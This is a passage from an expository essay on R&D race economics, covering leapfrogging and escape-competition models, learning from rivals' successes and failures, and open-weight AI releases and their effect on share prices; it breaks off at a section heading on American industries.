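### Pulling away or trading places

Economists use "increasing dominance" for races in which the leader tends to pull further ahead, and "action-reaction" for races in which the laggard tends to catch up or the lead changes hands. Some writers apply the terms to who spends more, and others to who wins the next advance. These can differ, as in Doraszelski's model, where the laggard can spend more than the leader but still usually fail to win the next advance.

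Vickers argued that the nature of product-market competition could determine which of the two patterns occurs. Suppose two firms bid for a patent that cuts the cost of making a product to 3 per unit. The leader's current cost is 4 per unit and the laggard's is 5, and at a price of p, buyers will buy 13 − p units.

If the firms compete on price, the one with lower costs undercuts the other and takes the whole market. If each chooses how much to produce and lets the market set the price, both stay in business. The table shows what they would earn before paying for the patent.

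| Competition | Patent goes to | Leader earns | Laggard earns | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On price | Leader | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| On price | Laggard | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| On quantity | Leader | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| On quantity | Laggard | 7.1 | 13.4 | 20.6 |

Under price competition, the patent is worth 16 to the leader and 9 to the laggard, so the leader wins the auction and increases its advantage. Under quantity competition, it is worth 8.9 to the leader and 9.4 to the laggard, so the laggard wins and takes the lead. In both cases, the patent goes to the firm whose win gives the higher joint profit. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist outbids a newcomer for the same reason.

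Vickers extended this to a series of patents, where firms look ahead to all later auctions. If a firm with higher costs earns nothing, as under price competition, the leader wins every patent. If joint profits are always higher when the trailing firm's costs are lower, the trailing firm wins every patent and the lead alternates. Quantity competition sometimes meets this condition. In the example above, if demand were only 10 units minus the price, the leader would narrowly win under quantity competition too.

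Fierce competition between products can reduce rivalry over time, because a firm that would earn nothing in second place fights hard to keep the lead. Vickers presented this link as a conjecture for further work. The model leaves out luck, and the winner of each patent jumps straight to the front, so the firms are never level and the escape-competition effect cannot arise.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that joint payoffs also matter in a race that involves luck. The gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff, although other effects can work against this. If the firms earn more in total when one is ahead, for example because level firms undercut each other, the leader tends to pull away. If they earn more in total when level, the gap tends to close.

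Even in a race that never ends, firms do not necessarily compete hardest when they are closest. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, where the gap between them is the difference in how many innovations each has introduced. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to have a chance of securing a lasting lead, and when it is behind, to win back the lead.

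### Level, overtaken or further behind

The table applies these models to the three ways a gap can change. In the tug-of-war entries, the firms start one step apart, and a rival that overtakes jumps straight to one step ahead. The entries for Doraszelski's model cover the case in which every unit of knowledge helps equally.

| Model | Laggard draws level | Rival overtakes | Leader extends its lead |
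|---|---|---|---|
| *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, slow news | Both sprint if the finish is near enough | Overtaken firm quits if two steps behind | Laggard quits and leader slows |
| Grossman and Shapiro | Both speed up | Ends the race | Ends the race |
| Vickers, tug-of-war | Laggard doubles its effort; total rises by a third | Firms swap effort levels; total unchanged | Both slow down |
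| Doraszelski | Laggard spends less; leader may go either way | Overtaken firm outspends new leader | Leader spends less; laggard may go either way |
| Vickers, price competition | Cannot happen | New leader wins later patents | Leader keeps winning |
| Vickers, joint profits higher when costs are closer | Cannot happen | Overtaken firm wins next patent | Laggard wins next patent |
| Hörner | Effort need not peak | Overtaken firm invests to regain the lead | Leader may invest to secure its lead |

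The effect of overtaking on total effort depends on the kind of race and how the rival passes the leader. In the tug-of-war, a rival that advances one step at a time first draws level, which raises total effort, and then goes ahead, which lowers it again. If it passes in a single jump, the firms exchange roles. In a race with a finish line, total effort may still rise because the new leader is closer to the end.

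Racing intensifies as the gap closes in some of these models, but not all. In the step models, this happens because a leader whose rival catches up loses its advantage and has to win it back. Racing may not intensify when past research keeps producing benefits without further spending, because a laggard that catches up then has less need to spend.

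## Why do level rivals invest the most?

Most of the race models described so far take the profit in each position as given. In the step-by-step model of Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, product-market competition determines how much level firms earn and therefore affects the research race.

### Two firms and one step

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) solves a simple version of the model exactly. Two firms share an industry indefinitely, and each innovation cuts a firm's production costs by the same proportion. Customers regard the two products as identical, so the firm with lower costs takes the whole market. The leader earns *π*₁ a year and the laggard earns nothing.

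Level firms may undercut each other until neither makes a profit, collude and split what a leader would earn, or do something in between. The parameter Δ measures how fierce this product-market competition is. Each level firm earns (1 − Δ)*π*₁, where *π*₁ is the leader's profit, so Δ = 0.5 means full collusion and Δ = 1 means a price war. Changing Δ affects only the profit of level firms, because the firms never collude when one is ahead.

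A firm pays *n*²/2 a year for a hazard rate of *n*, as in the running-cost contest. The laggard gets an additional hazard rate of *h* at no cost, because it can copy some of the leader's work. The gap can't exceed one step, because if the leader innovated again, the laggard would immediately copy the leader's previous technology and still be one step behind. The leader would gain nothing, so it does no research.

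### What each position is worth

Let *V*₁, *V*₀ and *V*₋₁ be the values of leading, being level and lagging, and let *n*₀ and *n*₋₁ be the efforts of a level firm and a laggard. At interest rate *r*, the values satisfy three equations.

*rV*₁ = *π*₁ − (*n*₋₁ + *h*)(*V*₁ − *V*₀)

*rV*₀ = (1 − Δ)*π*₁ + *n*₀(*V*₁ − *V*₀) − *n*₀(*V*₀ − *V*₋₁) − *n*₀²/2

*rV*₋₁ = (*n*₋₁ + *h*)(*V*₀ − *V*₋₁) − *n*₋₁²/2

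The left side of each equation is the interest a firm would earn in a year if it put the value of its position in a bank. The leader earns a profit but may lose its lead, at the rate *n*₋₁ + *h*. A level firm earns its own profit and pays for research. It has a chance of moving ahead and an equal chance of falling behind, because its rival is also trying to move ahead. The laggard earns no profit, but it pays for research and has a chance of drawing level.

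The best effort in each position again equals the gain from the next success, so *n*₀ = *V*₁ − *V*₀ and *n*₋₁ = *V*₀ − *V*₋₁. The algebra is simplest with an interest rate of zero, and Aghion and colleagues found in simulations that their results also hold at positive rates. Subtracting the second equation from the first then cancels every term that contains the laggard's effort, which leaves

*n*₀²/2 + *hn*₀ = Δ*π*₁

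The right side is how much more a leader earns each year than a level firm. Solving for *n*₀ gives the effort of a level firm:

*n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2Δ*π*₁) − *h*

The same steps with the second and third equations give the effort of a laggard:

*n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2*π*₁) − *h* − *n*₀

A higher Δ always raises *n*₀, which is the escape-competition effect. A level firm can't stop the price war, but it can escape by moving ahead, and a leader earns as much as it did before. The laggard's effort falls as *n*₀ rises, so fiercer competition always makes the laggard try less, because its next success would only take it into the price war. Aghion and his co-authors call this discouragement the Schumpeterian effect.

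### Why total innovation can fall

Suppose *h* = 0.1 and *π*₁ = 0.5, which is what a leader earns a year if each innovation halves production costs and customers spend 1 a year in total. Under full collusion, each level firm earns 0.25 a year and chooses a hazard rate of 0.61. In a price war, it earns nothing and chooses 0.90. It then loses about 0.41 a year on research while the firms are level, for the chance of a lead that pays 0.5 a year. The laggard's effort falls from 0.46 under collusion to 0.35 in a price war.

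The industry alternates between level and unlevel spells. Under full collusion, level spells last 10 months on average and unlevel ones last 21, so the industry is unlevel 69% of the time. In a price war, level firms break away sooner and laggards take longer to catch up. Level spells then last 7 months on average and unlevel ones last 27, so the industry is unlevel 80% of the time. Fiercer competition thus reduces the time the industry spends level, which is when firms do the most research. Economists call this the composition effect.

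Each full cycle contains two innovations, one by the firm that moves ahead and one by the firm that catches up. A cycle takes about 31 months under full collusion and 33 in a price war. Total innovation is therefore lower in a price war, at 0.72 a year instead of 0.77, even though each level firm works nearly 50% harder. Only the innovation that puts a firm ahead is new to the industry, so the best available technology advances at half the total rate, 0.39 steps a year under full collusion and 0.36 in a price war.

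With easier copying, the result changes. The table adds a case with *h* = 0.3.

| Free catch-up rate | Δ | Level firm's effort | Laggard's effort | Time unlevel | Innovations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 69% | 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.717 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

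At the higher copying rate, total innovation first rises with competition and then falls. The 2005 paper is best known for this inverted U, which Aghion and colleagues also found in British patent data. Fiercer competition speeds up innovation while firms are level and slows it while they are not. The gain outweighs the loss until the industry is unlevel more than two thirds of the time.

The rising half of the curve is missing when *h* = 0.1 because the industry is already past the peak under full collusion. With *π*₁ = 0.5, an inverted U appears only if *h* lies between about 0.14 and 0.47. More competition always reduces total innovation below that range and always increases it above. The curve can also be very shallow. When *h* = 0.3, the peak in the table is less than 3% above the lowest point, while the effort of level firms rises by more than half.

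### Fiercer competition is not a closer race

The escape-competition effect compares how much level firms invest under mild and fierce competition, so the gap between the firms is zero in both cases. It is easy to confuse with a separate implication of the model, which concerns how firms change their investment when a rival catches up.

In the example with *h* = 0.1, when the laggard catches up, the two firms' combined effort rises from 0.46 to 1.23 under full collusion and from 0.35 to 1.81 in a price war. Effort therefore rises even when the firms collude fully, but fiercer competition makes the increase larger.

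About four fifths of the jump under full collusion comes from the leader, whose effort rises from zero. That zero follows from the assumption that the laggard automatically copies the leader's previous step. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) justifies this assumption as an approximation for very large innovations, where being one step ahead already brings the leader nearly all the profit it could earn. The laggard's part of the jump has a firmer basis, because the paper proves that, in the one-step version, a level firm always tries harder than a laggard. In the model, moving ahead of a level rival adds more to a firm's profit than catching up with a leader does.

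The 2001 paper also contains a case in which the escape-competition effect holds, so fiercer competition makes level firms try harder, but closing a large gap reduces total effort. In this case, the rivals' products are not identical, a lead can grow without limit, and a single success lets the laggard close the whole gap, however wide. If each innovation is very small, a leader and a level firm make almost the same effort. A laggard five steps behind makes about five times that effort, because one success would gain it five steps. When it catches up, it cuts its effort by about four fifths, while the leader hardly changes its own.

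How research costs rise with effort also matters. Acemoglu and Akcigit's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012) begins with an example in which the gap is at most two steps and each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, the interest rate is 0.1, and a firm's yearly profits are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as its position goes from two steps behind to two steps ahead. The paper's formulas then give the following efforts.

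| Position | Effort |
|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 3.6 |
| One step behind | 2.7 |
| Level | 1.8 |
| One step ahead | 0.9 |
| Two steps ahead | 0 |

With constant costs, the firm furthest behind tries hardest. If the profit of a level firm falls from 2 to 1.5, the effort of level firms drops from 1.8 to 1.3, which is the opposite of the escape-competition effect. A firm will choose a moderate effort only if its gain from a success equals the cost, and its rival's effort has to keep the two equal. When a lead is very profitable, the firm behind must therefore try hard to hold down the lead's value. When level firms earn little, less effort is needed from the rival.

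Acemoglu and Akcigit use this example to make a point about patents. In their main model, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Rising costs are probably more realistic, since a firm that suddenly tries to double its pace runs short of good researchers and ideas. But the result that level firms invest the most depends on rising costs.

### When a lead can grow

In the main model of Acemoglu and Akcigit, leads have no upper limit and leaders can do useful research. They proved that if patents give every leader the same protection, level firms still make the greatest effort, and leaders make less the further ahead they get. A leader's profit grows with its lead, but each step adds less than the one before. If each innovation makes production 5% more efficient, the first step ahead brings the leader 4.8% of the industry's sales as profit, while the eleventh adds 2.9%. The laggard's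 effort doesn't depend on the gap, because one success closes a gap of any size.

Aghion and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in 2001 by solving a model on a computer. They chose the size and cost of innovations so that the model roughly matched growth and research spending in the postwar United States. Level firms did more research than leaders, and they did even more as competition increased, which the model represents by making their products closer substitutes. As competition rose from a very low level, laggards did more research at first, then less.

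More competition nearly always raised economic growth in these simulations. Growth fell at high levels of competition only when each innovation was far larger than American figures suggest. The escape-competition effect therefore still holds when leads can grow, but the inverted U depends more on the model's assumptions. The inverted U appears most readily in the one-step version, where a leader does no research and the industry loses two active researchers at the frontier whenever one firm gets ahead.

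Two extensions in the same paper bring the model closer to the races in the previous section. In the first, catching up gets harder as the gap widens. Leaders and level firms then do more research, because a lead lasts longer, while laggards do less. Firms are level less often, and competition reduces growth in more cases. The second lets a leader keep an innovation off the market so that the laggard can't learn from it. Leaders sometimes do this, but never when their newest innovation is only one step ahead of the laggard's technology. Aghion and colleagues also note that their main results would hold if a successful laggard moved slightly ahead of the leader instead of drawing level.

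Although level firms do the most research, a government may not speed up innovation by helping laggards catch up with distant leaders. In simulations by Acemoglu and Akcigit, the best patent policy protects large leads more than small ones and raises growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year. This is the reverse of what Aghion and colleagues suggested in 2001, which was weaker protection for firms with large leads. A firm one step ahead works harder if it expects a safe position further on, so protecting distant leaders also motivates firms with smaller leads. Weakening protection for all leaders equally kept more firms level but reduced growth, because it made a lead less valuable.

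### Patience and low interest rates

A patient laggard considers more than the low profits it would earn after drawing level. It also expects to escape that position later by pulling ahead, and fiercer competition makes the escape more valuable relative to staying level. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) call this the anticipated escape-competition effect in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. They explain it with a version of the one-step model that guided their experiments in Zurich.

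A price war discourages a patient laggard less than an impatient one. With *π*₁ = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1 as before, it cuts the laggard's effort by 25% when the interest rate is zero, and by 54%, from 0.28 to 0.13, when the rate is 0.5, which makes firms very impatient. In Aghion and colleagues' own equations for the one-step model, the laggard's effort falls with Δ at every interest rate. This contradicts their suggestion that a sufficiently patient laggard might respond to fiercer competition by trying harder.

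Low interest rates affect firms less equally when a leader can use its lead to build a bigger one. *Low Interest Rates, MarketPower, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) starts with an example in which a firm that gets two steps ahead keeps its lead forever. Leaders earn 1 a year whether they are one or two steps ahead, level firms earn 0.5 each, and laggards earn nothing. A firm one step ahead therefore does research only to make its lead permanent. Solving the example's equations at three interest rates gives these research efforts.

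| Interest rate | Laggard, one step behind | Level firm | Leader, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 3.79 | 3.75 |

At the highest interest rate, the laggard tries slightly harder than the leader. As the rate falls, every firm tries harder, but the leader's effort grows much faster. The leader needs only one more success to gain a permanent lead, which is worth 2 when the interest rate is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.1. The laggard's next success would only draw it level with the leader, and at the lowest rate, level firms each spend about 7 a year on research while earning 0.5. That prospect discourages the laggard and gives the leader a strong reason to avoid being caught.

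At low interest rates, these three efforts approach the proportions in Vickers' tug-of-war. Total effort still rises by about a third when the laggard draws level, but nearly all the increase comes from the laggard, because the leader was already working almost as hard as it could to prevent the laggard from catching up.

In the full model of Liu and colleagues, no lead is completely safe. The laggard stops doing research once it is far enough behind. The leader continues until its lead is at least that large, to guard against being drawn back into a close contest, and then stops too. As interest rates approach zero, industries spend more time with wide gaps between firms, and growth slows even though firms compete intensely whenever they are close.

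The result depends on gradual catch-up, although in the simple example it still holds if the laggard can sometimes leapfrog the leader. In the 2014 paper's one-step model, patience helps the laggard because the leader can't respond. When the leader can respond, it gains more from patience than the laggard does.

### More than two firms

A firm with several rivals can be level with one, ahead of another and behind a third. *Are Markups Too High?* (Cavenaile, Celik and Tian, 2023) uses a step-by-step model in which several large firms compete alongside many small ones. Small firms can grow into large ones, and a large firm drops out of the top group if it falls too far behind the leader. A successful innovation changes a firm's distance from every rival and may push one of them out of the group. A leader's response to a firm that catches up therefore depends on the positions of all the other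 firms.

Cavenaile and colleagues fitted the model to American data from 1976 to 2004. Within an industry, a firm's innovation first rises and then falls as its sales grow relative to its rivals', so the large firms that innovate most are neither the smallest nor the most dominant. They chose the model's parameters partly to match this pattern, so the match is not independent support for the model. The model also produced a similar rise and fall in innovation across industries as market concentration increases, which they had not chosen the parameters to match.

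They also modeled what would have happened if small firms had competed as strongly after 1994 as before. Growth fell by about a fifth because large firms could expect less profit from innovating. In the one-step model, a price war between level firms does not reduce the leader's profit, so a firm can escape it by moving one step ahead. But small firms keep taking some of a large firm's sales even when it leads. Competition encourages level firms to do more research only if it reduces the profit from staying level more than the profit from getting ahead.

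## What does a rival's breakthrough reveal about the technology?

The race models described so far assume that every firm knows how hard the next step is. If nobody knows, a firm can learn about its own chances from a rival's success. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which firms are unsure of the true hazard rate of discovery. When a rival completes an intermediate step, it moves ahead, which lowers the firm's chance of winning. But the rival's success may also suggest that the project is easier than the firm had thought.

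### Good news and lost position

Suppose two firms must each complete two steps to win a prize worth 10. A firm pays 1 a year while it works, and the interest rate is zero. The firms think there is a 50% chance that the first step is impossible. If it is possible, it takes each firm one year on average (a hazard rate of 1). The second step is certainly possible and takes two years on average (a hazard rate of 0.5). Each firm sees at once when the other completes a step, and a firm that quits can't come back.

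The longer both firms go without success, the more they doubt that the first step is possible. If it is possible, the probability that neither firm succeeds within *t* years is e^(−2*t*). The odds that it is possible start at 1 and fall to e^(−2*t*), so the firms' belief drops from 50% to 27% after six months. After 11 months it is 14%, and both quit because it would no longer be profitable for both to continue.

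If a rival completes the first step, the belief rises to 100%, but the firm is a step behind. It has a two-thirds chance of completing the first step before the leader completes the second. If it does, the firms are level with one step left. That position is worth 4 to each firm, which is half the prize minus an average of one year's costs. The attempt to catch up lasts eight months and costs 0.67 on average, so continuing is worth 2/3 × 4 − 0.67 = 2.

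| Situation | Belief that the first step is possible | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Level, at the start | 50% | 0.87 |
| Level, after six months without success | 27% | 0.18 |
| Rival has completed the first step | 100% | 2.00 |
| Firm itself has completed the first step | 100% | 5.33 |
| Level, and both firms know the step is possible | 100% | 3.17 |

If the rival succeeds immediately, the value of staying in the race more than doubles, from 0.87 to 2. The firm learns that the step is possible, which would raise the value to 3.17 if the firms were still level, but falling behind lowers it to 2. If both firms had known from the start that the step was possible, the rival's success would only lower the value, from 3.17 to 2. After six months without success, the firm is close to giving up and the value of continuing is only 0.18, so the same breakthrough raises it by more, again to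 2.

In this example, the good news outweighs the lost position if the firm had been less than about 78% sure that the step was possible. The balance also depends on how much work the rival has left. If the second step took six months on average instead of two years, the rival's success would barely lower the firm's value of continuing, from 1.27 at the start to 1.25. If it took three months, the value would fall from 1.35 to 0.78, because the rival would probably win before the firm could use what it had learned.

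A leader may therefore want to hide a breakthrough, because its position is worth 8 if the laggard gives up but only 5.33 if the laggard stays in the race. Choi suggests that the model could explain shelving, in which a firm holds back an innovation it has already made.

Firms in this example either work at full speed or quit. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms adjust their effort and found that they spend less as time passes without success, and may eventually leave. For a given belief, firms tend to spend more when they have more rivals. But the number of firms also affects how fast beliefs change, so spending per firm is not always higher in an industry with more competitors.

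### Showing or hiding progress

The organiser of a prize contest can decide what competitors learn about each other. Netflix, for example, offered a prize for improving its recommendation algorithm by 10%, with a first progress prize for a 1% improvement. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) analyses a contest with two competitors and two stages, the first of which may be impossible. It compares showing progress on a public leaderboard with announcing nothing until somebody wins.

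A leaderboard spreads good news quickly, but it also makes a lack of news more discouraging. In the worked example, a competitor's belief falls to 27% after six months without success on a public leaderboard. If progress is hidden, it falls only to 37%, because the rival may have completed the first step in secret. Competitors therefore keep trying for longer when progress is hidden.

Bimpikis and colleagues found that, for the same expected spending on prizes, a hidden contest with a single final prize is more likely to produce the innovation than a leaderboard that keeps both competitors in to the end. But when the innovation arrives, it comes sooner on average with the leaderboard. In the hidden contest, a competitor may lose hope and quit even though the other has already shown that the first stage is possible.

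They also studied a compromise in which the organiser reveals nothing until the date when discouraged competitors would quit, then reveals any progress. This worked better for the organiser than the leaderboard. It also worked better than the fully hidden contest when success looked unlikely at the outset and the second stage was very slow.

Learning from a rival's breakthrough that the first step is possible won't keep a laggard in the contest if the final prize is too small. With the costs and hazard rates of the worked example, the leader will finish the second step for any prize above 2, but the laggard needs a prize of at least 4 to continue. If the prize is between 2 and 4, a laggard that entered because of an intermediate award would quit when it learned that the first step was possible.

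### When knowing more is a disadvantage

A firm can also learn from a rival's decision to give up. Awaya and Krishna (2021), in *Startups and Upstarts*, modelled a race between an established firm and a startup for a single discovery that may be impossible. The firms have the same costs and abilities, but the established firm has more reliable private evidence about whether the discovery is possible. If each firm worked alone, the established firm would succeed at least as often as the startup. But the race has an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more.

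Suppose again that the prize is 10, work costs 1 a year, the hazard rate is 1 if the discovery is possible, and both firms start out believing there is a 50% chance that it is. A firm should then quit when its belief falls to 10%, because a 10% chance of a prize of 10 is worth 1, which is what a year of work costs. The established firm's evidence is right 80% of the time and the startup's 60%.

If the established firm's evidence is unfavourable, it starts out believing there is a 20% chance and quits after five months without success. A startup with favourable evidence infers from the exit that the established firm's evidence was unfavourable. Given both pieces of evidence and the five months of failure, the startup still believes there is a 14% chance, so it continues for another five months, during which only it can win.

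The established firm would have had to stay for 19 months to find out what the startup knew, because a startup with unfavourable evidence would take its rival's continued presence as a good sign and stay that long. The startup's evidence is too weak to justify the expense. The startup has to wait only five months to learn something much more reliable.

Awaya and Krishna found that this is the only possible outcome when the established firm's evidence is much better than the startup's. Each firm would still gain from improving its own evidence. The startup's advantage comes entirely from what it learns by seeing whether its rival quits. If the firms can't see each other quit, the better-informed firm earns more.

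### What drug developers learn from failed trials

Drug development is a good setting for studying how companies learn from rivals, because they usually disclose which diseases they are targeting, which biological mechanisms they are using and when they abandon a project. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used records from 1997 to 2014 to study projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Only about a third of these projects go on to phase III. Krieger estimated how their abandonment rate changed after a competitor's drug failed in phase II or III.

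When a competing drug fails, the others have a larger market, but the failure may also show that the approach doesn't work. Krieger separated these effects by comparing failures of drugs that targeted the same disease as a project, used the same biological mechanism, or both.

| What the failed drug shared with the project | Change in the project's exit rate |
|---|---|
| Disease and mechanism | More than doubled |
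| Mechanism only | Rose 18% |
| Disease only | No change on average |

For drug companies, bad news about the technology outweighed the benefit of losing a competitor. The failure of a rival drug with a different mechanism encouraged companies to continue only when few others were working on the same disease. Companies also reacted less when their own projects were in the final stage of trials, presumably because they had more evidence of their own by then.

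News of one company's failure can lead rivals to stop similar projects. In 2018, the American company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

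Two drugs with the same mechanism might fail independently for the same reason, and the data would then look as if one company had learned from the other's failure. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects that were less likely to have failed on their own, and concluded that such coincidences did not explain the results. By a rough calculation, companies would have run 3.7% more project-quarters of phase II trials without this learning, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

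The study supports half of Choi's argument, since it shows that firms treat a rival's failure as evidence about their own projects but does not measure whether a rival's success makes them try harder. Drug companies also have unusually clear information about each other, because regulators require them to register trials and investors expect prompt news of failures.

### Publishing as a move in the race

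A firm can also choose what its rivals learn. In Bar (2006), *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, a laggard publishes its findings when the leader is close to winning. The findings become part of the prior art, the public knowledge that patent offices use to judge whether an invention is new. The leader must then achieve more to earn a patent. Publication sets back both firms, but it prolongs the race and gives the laggard a chance to catch up. Firms are more likely to publish if they are patient and have a high probability of success.

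A leader may publish to persuade a follower that it has little chance of winning. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, lists several ways to do this, including announcing a product early, showing a prototype at a trade fair and publishing interim findings. In one of Gill's equilibria, the leader can also deter the follower by disclosing nothing, because silence makes the follower very pessimistic.

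Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very large rewards for winning can make firms conceal interim breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall because others can't build on them. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, found that policies that push every firm to disclose more can also do harm, especially when competition is severe.

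Like Bar's laggard, a lab that releases the weights of a strong model makes the leader's advantage worth less, because customers get something close to the leader's product without paying the leader. Other labs may also learn from the released model or build on it.

But an open-weight release does not take a patent away from the leader. The leader can still finish its next model, sell it and study the one its rival has given away. The timing usually differs too. Bar's laggard publishes during the race, whereas *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models open-weight release as a choice a developer makes after finishing a model.

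*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that labs may also release weights because they want early adoption and more competition among language models. It contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which may treat advanced AI as a tool for its other businesses. Some large firms release only smaller or older models, which limits how far a release can undercut the leader.

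The weights also don't contain everything that customers pay for. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) notes that a customer usually buys a service that also includes software tools, computing capacity and contractual guarantees. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects users to many models, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American labs grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. But their share of all use fell from 64% to 23% over the same period, so open models took much of the growth.

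### Two releases and the stock market

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares how share prices moved after two Chinese labs announced open-weight models close to the best available. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. The main American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies' shares fell the most.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
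|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba (Chinese conglomerate with an AI lab) | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, or Z AI (Chinese AI lab) | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 gave other labs information about cost, feasibility and competitive position at once. DeepSeek estimated that training the model underlying R1 had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for several leading models ranged from $79 million to $192 million. It charged less than a twentieth as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. If those figures were right, AI developers might need far fewer chips, which would explain the fall in Nvidia's share price. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning,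 so other labs could infer that they might build such a model without the budget of a leading American lab. R1 also narrowed the gap between DeepSeek and the leaders.

K3 revealed much less about cost. Running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was slower. Taboga suggests that investors learned mainly that another credible supplier had arrived at the existing price. That would most hurt labs in a similar position, such as Zhipu AI, which had the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3. Alibaba and Tencent also release open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares fell by less than 2%.

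Taboga calls this evidence descriptive rather than causal. Both periods fell during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting in the US–Iran war. Choosing the dates also required judgement, because R1 came out on 20 January but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, which may differ from what a lab's managers conclude about their own research.

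Investors can also misread a breakthrough. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's cost figures, and the expected fall in demand for AI chips did not happen. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April grew from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026, as cheaper models led people to use more AI and newer kinds of model needed more computation per task.

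## How have firms responded to rivals' innovations?

Economists have studied companies' patents, research budgets and products to learn how the companies themselves, rather than their investors, respond to a rival's breakthrough. An ideal study would compare a company's research spending before and after a rival's position changed suddenly, for reasons unrelated to that company. Hardly any studies do this. Most compare industries or firms that faced different amounts of competition over several years, so they provide more evidence about the escape-competition effect than about what happens when a gap between rivals opens or closes.

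### Competition and patents in Britain

Aghion and colleagues tested their 2005 model on data from 1973 to 1994 for 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, across 17 broad industries. The sample included every firm whose name began with A to L, plus all the large research spenders. For each industry and year, they calculated the average number of US patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that were cited more often by later ones. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, so an industry where firms kept 5% of sales as profit scored 0.95.

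Patents rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95 and then fell. The estimated curve implies that an industry produces about 36% fewer weighted patents than at the peak if its margin is 10%, and about 31% fewer if its margin is 1%. The peak is close to the median score, so the data cover both sides of the curve well.

Patents can also affect competition, since a firm that innovates successfully may drive out rivals and raise its margin. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and interventions by the British competition authority. These affected different industries at different times, for reasons that had little to do with innovation. The curve kept almost the same shape. It also appeared when they replaced patents with research spending, but was not statistically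 significant, because most British firms did not have to report their research spending before 1990.

The same data can be used to test whether level rivals innovate more. Aghion and colleagues measured how far each firm's productivity fell short of that of the most productive firm in its industry, then averaged these shortfalls to get the industry's gap. More competitive industries had wider gaps, as the model predicts. This supports the model because one might expect competition to narrow the gap by driving the least productive firms out of business.

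In their chart, industries with smaller gaps also patent more at every level of competition. The regression supports this pattern less strongly. At a competition score of 0.95, its coefficients imply slightly more patents in industries with wider gaps. The two coefficients involving the gap are jointly statistically significant, but neither is significant on its own. In a 2005 note using American data, Aamir Hashmi found no consistent evidence that industries with smaller gaps innovate more.

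Even a clear result would not show how firms react when a laggard catches up. The firms in an industry may stay technologically level for decades because their technology is easy to copy, and easy copying itself affects patenting.

Later work on the same data has given mixed support for the inverted U. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, noted that the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals in 1982, partway through the period, which matters because the data count American patents. Correa found a break in the early 1980s, with no inverted U on either side of it. More competition went with more patents from 1973 to 1982, but there was no relationship between the two from 1983 to 1994.

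Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, pointed out that Aghion and colleagues had fitted a quadratic curve, which cannot level off and so may turn downwards even if competition merely stops helping innovation. Gelman used a curve that could rise, flatten or fall on either side of a bend, and still found an inverted U with a probability above 99%. But this result assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also questioned whether profit margins and patents are good measures of competition and innovation, and noted that the original study compares patents with margins in the same year. A research project started in response to competition would rarely produce a patent that quickly.

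### Conflicting results from American industries

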